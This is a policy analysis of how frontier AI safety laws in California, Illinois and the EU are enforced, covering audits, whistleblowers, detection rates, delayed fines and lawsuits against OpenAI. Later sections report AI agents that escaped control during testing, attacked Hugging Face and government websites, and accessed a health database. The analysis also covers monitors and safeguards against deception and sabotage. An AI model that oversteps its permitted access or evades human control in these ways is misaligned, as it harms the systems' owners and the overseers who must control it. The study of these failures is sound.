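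The factories' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut back the most. The trial did not raise the penalties for pollution, which the regulator had already used to cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before. This is one of the clearest cases of detection acting as the binding constraint, because the existing penalties were severe enough to change behaviour once the regulator could expect honest reports.

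Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot tell which mattered most. They think the changes reinforce one another, since higher pay without surprise checks would still allow bribes. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. A second engineer can check a pollution reading ten days later, but an auditor's opinion of a company's safety culture is much harder to check.

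Financial auditing has the same conflict of interest, and accountants have strict professional rules to control it. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* expects AI auditors to work like accounting firms. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because outside auditors uncover only a small share of corporate frauds. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so their auditors could easily end up in that position.

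### The new audit duties

Yearly audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the documents the company has published. The auditor must judge whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls.

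The act prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Gujarat's rules included a limit of three years in a row with the same auditor and a threat to ban auditors who filed false reports, but false reporting was still routine. Illinois has not adopted random assignment, a central fund or repeat checks.

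An AI developer's auditor would face more publicity than a pollution auditor did, which could make a false report riskier. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days, so journalists and rivals will read them. Because the Attorney General's copy is also redacted, an investigator could see that an auditor found a departure without learning enough to prove it.

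It's not yet clear who will do the audits. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the act "describes a profession that does not exist".

California laws signed in September 2026 set up a state registry of auditors and a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A bill called the Assure Act would go further by placing outside auditors inside AI companies and extending the state's rules to more companies and to model development, Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*. An embedded auditor would see much more than a visiting one, but may also grow close to the people under examination. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice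 between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside ones with more independence.

The EU has no yearly audit for AI models, but Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The company does not pick its examiner, which avoids the Gujarat problem. The Commission can do this only when the company's own information is insufficient or when investigating a large-scale risk, so the power is closer to an investigation than a routine inspection. A voluntary code of practice also asks developers of the riskiest models to bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

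### Secrets, security and cost

Developers object that auditors could leak valuable secrets. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that even the right to send a model questions can help a rival, because people have used it to extract training data and copy a model's abilities. An auditor with the weights could do much more damage, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Every new person with access is also another target for hackers and spies.

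Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show their secrets to accountants, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. During a merger, for example, lawyers often use a "clean team", whose members see a rival's confidential data but take no part in decisions that could exploit it. AI auditors could work on the company's premises and computers, and face legal penalties for leaks. Technical protection is less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an auditor test a model while each side's material stays hidden from the other, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

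Illinois takes the same approach. Its act lets developers require auditors to work on site and restrict them from taking notes or copying documents. Those rules protect secrets but weaken the audit, because an auditor without notes will struggle to defend an unwelcome finding later. The investigation at OpenAI shows how far such limits can go when the company sets the terms.

Goyal and colleagues suggest bargaining over what the auditor receives. A developer that will not open up its model could instead allow many more questions or supply more computing power. That could be a good trade for some tasks, such as estimating unequal treatment, but it would be a poor one when the auditor suspects that the developer is swapping answers, a case in which access to the model's internals was decisive.

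Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest companies. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of a year's revenue. Staff would also have to spend time on the audit, and a long one could delay a release. A fairer objection is that voluntary audits put careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for scrutiny that careless companies avoid. A legal duty on all large developers would remove that disadvantage.

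The size of the fine does affect whether companies take the audit seriously. In Illinois, even a repeat violation costs a developer at most $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If a missing audit counted as one violation, paying the fine could be cheaper than several years of AAL-3 scrutiny. Everyone would notice the missing audit, so the cap on fines would be the binding constraint. But a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have little reason to skip the audit, because the act sets no minimum length and the developer could hire whoever offered a short, cheap one.

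## How much do whistleblowers reveal?

An auditor who spends a few months at a company may never hear about a skipped safety test, but the engineer whose manager cancelled it would know the same day. Insiders matter most for detecting violations of procedure rules, because examining a finished model reveals almost nothing about how its developer tested it. They matter less for disclosure rules, since anyone can notice a missing transparency report.

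A whistleblower is someone who reports wrongdoing they learned about through work, whether to a manager, an authority or the public. Nobody has measured how often AI staff report violations, so the best available evidence comes from corporate fraud.

### How fraud comes to light

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, 2026) covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated around the world. Tips exposed 43% of the cases, internal audits 15%, and outside auditors only 2%, although 83% of the organisations had outside auditors checking their accounts. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employee tips exposed roughly a quarter of the frauds.

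These figures probably overstate how effective whistleblowing would be at an AI developer. The ACFE studies people who enrich themselves at their employer's expense, so the employer is the victim and usually wants to know. When a company skips a test to save money, the manager who receives the tip may have given the order.

Companies that deceive their investors are a closer comparison. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 articles on each case to find who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17%, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, 7%. When they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose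 to 24%.

The 17% may be too low, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist or an analyst. But the person the press calls the whistleblower sometimes comes late to the story. In the Enron case, Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee the media named as the whistleblower.

### The frauds that nobody finds

These percentages leave out frauds that stayed hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many do, using the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large listed American companies were Andersen clients in 2001. After the Enron scandal they all had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them much more closely than other companies.

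Suppose that the same share of companies, r, was cheating in both groups before the scandal. Ordinary scrutiny catches a share d of the cheats, and the extra scrutiny catches a larger share, D. The share of companies caught is then r × d among ordinary companies and r × D among Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first by the second removes the unknown r:

(r × d) / (r × D) = d/D

D is at most 1, so d is at most this ratio. If 1% of ordinary companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients were caught cheating, ordinary scrutiny caught at most a third of the cheats. The researchers counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the extra scrutiny could not have deterred them.

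Their best estimate is that only 33% of frauds come to light in normal times, with an interval from 24% to 45%. Four measures of misconduct gave figures between 29% and 52%. They infer that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Almost all the detected cases ended in settlements, so the frauds are alleged, not proven.

The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. Earlier studies had found that they corrected their accounts about as often as similar companies, though the assumption may seem doubtful after Enron. If Andersen's clients did cheat more, the true detection rate is higher than the estimate.

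If 33% of corporate frauds come to light and employees expose 17% of those, employees expose about 6% of all corporate frauds. This figure is rough because the two studies define fraud differently. In the earlier example of a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the European Commission had to learn of about 9% of violations to deter one that saved €20 million, and about 89% to deter one that gained €200 million. If AI violations came to light as often as corporate frauds do, the Commission could deter the smaller violation but not the larger one. If it learned only of the 6% that employees exposed, it could deter neither.

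Outsiders can find clues to corporate fraud, such as odd accounts, but a skipped test leaves no clues outside the company. A regulator enforcing procedural rules would therefore depend on insiders much more than the SEC does.

### What rewards can do

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays people who voluntarily provide original information 10% to 30% of the money it collects, provided the information leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The awards come from a fund financed by violators' penalties. The SEC may reduce an award if the whistleblower waited too long to report or took part in the wrongdoing, and may raise it if the whistleblower also reported the problem inside the company.

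Another law, the False Claims Act, lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. This gives health care workers an unusually strong incentive to report fraud, since the government pays for much of American medicine. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in all other industries. Those who sued successfully under the act collected $46.7 million on average.

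The gap persisted when the researchers controlled for other differences between industries, but the comparison was not an experiment. Nurses and billing clerks may recognise health care fraud more easily than ordinary office workers recognise accounting fraud. Even so, the gap is the strongest evidence that money prompts insiders to come forward.

Legal protection alone has a weaker record. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron, barred companies from retaliating against staff who reported fraud, but Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it led more employees to speak up. Their data ended in 2004, so the law had little time to work. Officials' narrow reading of the law did not help either. Two senators objected that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the person worked for a subsidiary and not for the listed company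 itself (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*). Congress closed that gap in 2010.

The SEC's payments to whistleblowers have fallen sharply. It awarded over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal year 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024) and a little over $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). It then rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. Payments later recovered to more than $88 million for 25 people, although Whistleblower Network News notes that the SEC was still approving smaller awards than in earlier years. Advocates warn that fewer awards will mean fewer tips, which is plausible,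 but nobody has yet shown that this decline has had that effect.

Neither SB 53 nor the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers offers a reward, and a reward on the SEC's model would do little in California. The SEC pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million, and SB 53 caps the fine for one violation at $1 million, so no single violation would qualify. Even without that floor, an insider could receive at most 30% of that fine, or $300,000. The EU's cap allows much larger fines, and 10% of a €900 million fine would be €90 million.

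When a whistleblower's reward is a share of the fine, a low penalty cap can also keep the detection probability low, because insiders have less reason to report violations. Raising the cap then leads to both larger fines and more frequent detection. A legislature could make the reward independent of the cap by paying a fixed sum from public funds.

### What speaking costs

Employees did not identify themselves in 45% of the cases they exposed. Of the employees who were named, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, made them quit or significantly changed their duties. Many told reporters something like "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't". Dyck and colleagues point out that such figures understate the harm to whistleblowers, because people who expected even worse treatment probably kept quiet.

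Outside auditors who exposed a client's fraud were more likely to lose that client than auditors who did not, and they did not win significantly more business elsewhere.

### Whom the AI laws protect

California protects AI staff in two tiers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The state's general labour law already protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, including a breach of SB 53. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. That danger must be specific and substantial, and must result from a catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

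The labour code, as FindLaw reproduces it, also forbids contracts that would stop a covered employee from making such a report. Large frontier developers must run an internal channel where these employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who reported on its investigation every month, and its directors every quarter. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can recover legal fees, according to the California Legislature's text of the act.

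The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive sets minimum protections that each member state must write into law. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who reasonably believe that what they report is true. From August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. Staff can use their company's channel or go straight to an authority, and since November 2025 the Commission's AI Office has run an online tool that accepts anonymous reports. The directive also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation, which SB 53 does not. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this omission matters in the San Francisco area, where couples often both work in AI. But European protection rests on national employment laws, so it probably gives little help to an engineer in California.

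The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would let employees who face retaliation get their jobs back and recover twice their lost pay. They would only have to show that their whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation.

| Rules | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
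|---|---|---|---|
| California, first tier | Any employee, but not contractors | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate |
| California, second tier | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Also a danger from a catastrophic risk that breaks no law | The Attorney General, a federal authority, managers, or such colleagues |
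| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | A breach of the AI Act | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in limited cases |
| Federal bill (not yet law) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, or a substantial and specific danger to which the company has not responded appropriately | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

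The bill's prospects were unclear in late 2026. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, it was before one committee in each chamber. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this the whistleblower bill's best chance of a vote. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

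Congress was still settling the defence bill in early December. Any bill it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress has already asked the new Congress, in which Democrats will hold the majority, to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).

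Even if the bill passed, it would cover only breaches of federal law, and the main American rules on frontier AI are state laws. Gitau and colleagues observe that the bill would not protect a researcher who reports a breach of California's safety framework rules. It also omits people who work for outside testing organisations, who might be the first to notice that a developer had reported its results selectively. The company could also answer a complaint by pointing to any response it had made to the danger, however cosmetic.

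### The dispute over SB 53's protections

Critics say California's AI law protects too few whistleblowers. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the act leaves out contractors, consultants and outside auditors. She also calls the threshold of 50 deaths or injuries unprecedented in whistleblower law and warns that companies will litigate over every qualification. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, protects contractors and people who report a serious danger to a single person.

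The Institute for Law & AI, which considers the protections a partial success, sets out the case for the narrower text. Staff who work on dangerous incidents are best placed to judge a risk, so limiting this tier to them should produce better-informed reports. The definition is also loose enough to include most people whose work involves safety, and perhaps everyone in information security, though a court may have to decide. Any employee can still report a breach of the act, including a false statement about safety or a failure to follow the published framework.

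Much of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to detecting violations, because the high threshold applies only to dangers that no rule covers yet. If a developer promised in its framework to test every model for biological weapons risks and then skipped a test, any employee with reasonable cause to believe this had happened could tell the Attorney General.

The reply does not work for contractors. AI companies often hire them to run safety tests and attack models in search of weaknesses, so the person who sees a skipped test may have no protection. Contractors could try to persuade a court that long, full-time work for one company made them employees.

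Penalties for retaliation are also small. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for punishing a whistleblower. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 16 seconds. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company more, but Luskin notes that the act does not explicitly mention back pay or compensatory damages.

### What AI insiders have revealed so far

In the best-known case, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024, refused, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The dispute exposed a company practice, but not a breach of a safety rule. The Institute for Law & AI credits it with helping to persuade lawmakers that AI staff needed protection.

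In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The letter was a general warning and did not accuse any company of breaking a particular rule.

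A case from January 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Her complaint concerned a specific product, but outsiders cannot tell why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to the remaining employees.

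In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that went viral. Anthropic's chief executive then called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic's systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A public warning can change the debate, but Coxon's gave an enforcement agency little to investigate because it was about the direction of the whole industry.

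The report closest to a specific failure came at the end of that month. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* article about OpenAI staff who had warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely. Executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. These complaints were about a procedure. If OpenAI's framework had promised stronger oversight, SB 53 would have protected the employees for warning their managers or the Attorney General. But the act does not explicitly protect employees who go to the press, even when managers have ignored them and the danger is imminent.

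That is a serious omission, given how many frauds journalists exposed in the study by Dyck and colleagues. The EU's directive does protect public disclosure in some cases, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

No insider in these cases is publicly known to have told an authority that a developer had broken an AI safety law. The laws are new, and some reports may be confidential. The companies themselves revealed the known incidents that September in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including US government websites. From 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish anonymised yearly summaries of covered employees' reports, which should provide the first count.

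### Why insiders stay silent

A violation is more likely to surface when more people know about it. If each witness independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 100 witnesses, 45% with 30 and only 10% with five. A company-wide decision to train on pirated books is therefore much more likely to be reported than a small team's decision to skip a test. These figures are optimistic because they assume witnesses act independently, when the same contract or the same fear may silence all of them.

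The risk of losing shares is a particular deterrent in AI, where shares can make up much of a researcher's pay. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in shares and sees a one-in-four chance of losing them by speaking up. The expected loss is $500,000, more than the largest reward an SEC-style program could pay from a $1 million fine. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state that taking back shares counts as retaliation, since a court might otherwise treat the value of a private company's stock as too speculative. Immigration status is another pressure, according to Gitau and colleagues. The federal bill does not mention it, so staff whose visas depend on their employer could lose the right to stay in the country.

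Anonymous channels reduce these risks only partly. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies could often work out who made a report, especially if only a few employees are allowed to use the channel, and SB 53 does not expressly stop them from trying.

Some insiders are also wrong. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. It also barred five people from the programme for repeated frivolous claims. An AI engineer who has seen only part of a project may honestly believe that a test never took place when another team had run it. Whistleblower laws generally protect such a mistake if the belief was reasonable, because otherwise only people with complete proof would speak. But investigators must then sort the tips, and innocent companies may have to open confidential files to answer them. OnLabor describes this as a trade-off between disclosure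 and trade secrets, and argues that the federal bill protects more whistleblowers than SB 53 while still safeguarding employers' legitimate interests.

A good tip can also raise the chance of proving a violation. The SEC describes whistleblowers who explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and told investigators which documents to demand. An AI regulator with few technical staff might need that help even more.

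Insiders can report only what they notice and recognise as wrong. Anthropic's grading error affected three models before the company found it, and until then its staff had nothing to report. The wording of a developer's framework also affects what insiders can recognise as wrong. An engineer can tell when a company has broken a promise to test each new model for biological weapons risks before release, but if the company promises only "appropriate" testing, the engineer must guess whether it broke the law and whether the law would protect anyone who reported it.

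## What happens once a violation has been found?

A tip or a newspaper story leads to a penalty only if an authority acts on it. According to the rival explanation, enforcement fails at this step. The clearest test is a violation that anyone can see, and California may have had such a case since the summer of 2026.

### The missing risk ratings

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The company promised to assess each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and "loss of control", in which an AI system escapes human control. Each model would get a tier from one to three for each danger, which would determine the precautions.

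OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that none of the three system cards, the public reports that accompany OpenAI's models, gave any tiers. The Midas Project, a non-profit that watches AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times that year.

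OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had published evaluations of the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest rating. It described the new framework as an explanation of how its existing practices meet regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control. That omission is hard to defend, because a cyber rating under the older policy might substitute for a cyber tier under the new framework, but the older policy has no rating that could substitute for a loss-of-control assessment.

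OpenAI could also argue that it promised only to assign tiers, not to publish them. But SB 53 requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, along with the results. OpenAI may therefore have broken a disclosure rule if it assigned the tiers and left them out, or a procedure rule if it never assigned them. Outsiders can see that the tiers are missing, but they would need OpenAI's files to find out why.

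The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February, when OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cyber risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extra safeguards against deception and sabotage at that level, and the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods.

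OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this kind of independence. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found no ambiguity. A court would have to decide both what the framework meant and whether the model met the condition, so the accusation would be much harder to prove than the missing tiers.

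### What California did next

The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It appears to have taken no public action over the missing tiers since September, though it may be investigating confidentially.

The California Attorney General's Office did pursue OpenAI over a different matter, the July break-in at Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The office also mentioned broader monitoring of the industry's compliance with state law in its announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta sued on 16 November.

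The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI also admitted to the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

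OpenAI disputes this picture. Its spokesperson said that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). There is some support for the claim that others have the same problem, since METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

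This authority sued only four months after the attack, so it was willing to act. The cover of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law but not SB 53, perhaps partly because SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow to cover the attack. SB 53 could still play a part in the case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and a breach of another statute can count as unlawful.

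The size of the possible penalties may be another reason. SB 53 would allow fines of up to $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases without tiers as one violation, or up to $12 million if it counted each of the 12 missing tiers. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a company that misleads the public can commit many violations. In a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted more than 200,000 violations of that law and a related advertising law, and an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties in 2022.

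A low cap can therefore discourage an authority from suing as well as fail to deter a developer. A lawsuit over the missing tiers would be the first test of the statute, against a rich defendant, for a few million dollars. A prosecutor with limited staff would understandably choose the hacking case, which also has victims.

The lawsuit also shows that other violations can remain undetected after one is found. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack in July. The state learned of about 80 other losses of control only because it was investigating that attack, and it still doesn't know whether the list is complete.

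### Other enforcers

Other officials cannot enforce SB 53, but they can use other laws. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In their letter, they criticised OpenAI for letting the agent run without its usual filters and for failing to confirm that the environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

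Florida had already sued in June over ChatGPT's safety. PPC Land (2026) reports that the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation and the return of profits, and has named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, with many claims resembling those that Meta had settled in August. The states filed separately but hired the same lawyers, and their filings share long identical passages. Sharing lawyers lets a small state bring a case it could hardly afford alone. But these suits rest on general consumer law, so they put little direct pressure on a developer to follow its safety framework.

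Private groups have also gone to court. In November four organisations asked a California court to restrain Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), lists incidents the press had already covered, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to an Australian government health database. The groups do not need the Attorney General's agreement to sue, but the law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, which the groups may struggle to show. Private plaintiffs can obtain an injunction but not civil penalties.

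### The European Commission's powers

The Commission can fine a developer just for refusing a request for information, which gives it a remedy for the stonewalling that California complains of. Stan notes that this power covers both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can also fine a company that supplies misleading information or denies its examiners access to a model.

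The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must still follow a long procedure before it can fine a company. It must send the company its preliminary findings, let it respond, and show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The company can then appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so the Commission cannot yet punish most failings in them.

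The powers were only four months old in early December 2026, so it was too early to judge how the Commission would use them. Its enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that a first fine could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025. One of the violations was selling users a blue tick that the Commission considered a misleading sign of a verified identity. Anyone with an account could see the ticks, so the two-year wait was not due to difficulty detecting the violation.

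### Two cases about faces

The case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, shows how long punishment can take. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from September 2017 the company used millions of faces from its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition technology. NBC News exposed the practice in May 2019. The FTC announced a settlement in January 2021 and made it final that May, three years and eight months after the conduct began.

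Everalbum paid no fine, but it agreed to an order to delete the models and algorithms it had built with its customers' photographs, so there was no appeal. Such an order can cost a company far more than a capped fine, because the company loses the model's value. But models lose value quickly. By the time of the settlement, the company, now called Paravision, had closed the app and said that its newest model used none of its customers' data. Deletion is also useless once the developer has published the model's weights, because other people hold copies.

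Appeals can leave a penalty unsettled for years. Clearview AI's scraping of photographs became public in January 2020, and in May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner fined the company about £7.5 million and ordered it to delete the data of British residents. A tribunal overturned both decisions in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, which the judges thought put its work outside British data protection law. A higher tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025 and sent the case back, so more than five years after the scraping became public, British courts had still not finally decided whether Clearview must pay.

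Other European regulators fined Clearview but had trouble collecting the money. France fined the company €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not shown that it had complied. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024 and began to consider holding its directors personally liable, since Clearview had no European office and earlier fines had not changed its conduct. Frontier developers with large European sales would find such fines much harder to ignore.

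Delay weakens a penalty even when the company eventually pays. If a company values money next year at a fraction 1/(1 + r) of money today, a fine F that arrives t years later has a present value of

F / (1 + r)^t

Discounted at 20% a year, a rate a fast-growing company might use, a €900 million fine four years away is worth €434 million today. For the company with a turnover of €30 billion, this raises the sanction probability needed to deter a violation that saves €20 million from 2.2% to 4.6%. The EU's cap partly corrects for this because it depends on turnover in a recent year, so a company whose turnover grows by 20% a year would face a proportionally larger fine. California's cap stays at $1 million, and a fine of that size four years away is worth about $480,000 today at the same rate.

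### Staff, proof and political will

California's complaint names eight lawyers besides Bonta. They face one of the richest companies in the world over a technology that few lawyers understand. The EU is better staffed. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 people, although they included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as engineers, and the office has other duties.

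Both compete with the companies for the same experts. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, one has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, one has joined Anthropic, and another has joined OpenAI. The office must also decide which incident reports deserve attention, and the Carnegie report lists this among the choices that will shape the law for years.

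In a civil case the state only has to show that a violation more likely than not occurred. Vague promises are a bigger obstacle, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows. SB 53 also excuses false statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an authority may prove that a safety claim was wrong and still lose.

Political will varies with the subject. Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). That summer, OpenAI had asked California to strengthen the law it once opposed (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Federal signals were mixed. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, describes reports that the FTC was likely to escalate a probe of several developers, just as companies were starting to adopt a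 self-regulatory framework from President Trump.

Some developers challenge rules in court before anyone can enforce them. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block a California law that requires developers to disclose what they trained on. xAI argued that the law was unconstitutional and would destroy trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A state that must defend its law while pursuing violators has fewer lawyers for each task.

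### Where the chain breaks

This table gives the weakest step for each kind of rule, judging by the violations that have come to light.

| Kind of rule | Violations that came to light | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|
| Data rule | Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books; Everalbum deleted its models; Clearview resisted several fines | Detection, and collection when the company is out of reach |
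| Scale rule | Too few disputes to judge | Detection for smaller developers, whose failures to report also carry no fine under SB 53 |
| Procedure rule | Critics and OpenAI disagreed over what its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex | Detection, then proof when the promise is vague |
| Disclosure rule, missing information | The tiers for three OpenAI releases | The decision to sue, and the penalty cap |
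| Disclosure rule, false or partial information | California accuses OpenAI of withholding incidents | Detection |

The missing tiers support the rival explanation, but only for a narrow class of violations. Outsiders noticed the omission in public documents, and the state has apparently not acted. But only three months have passed, and the state may reasonably think its lawyers should give more attention to more than 80 losses of control than to an incomplete system card.

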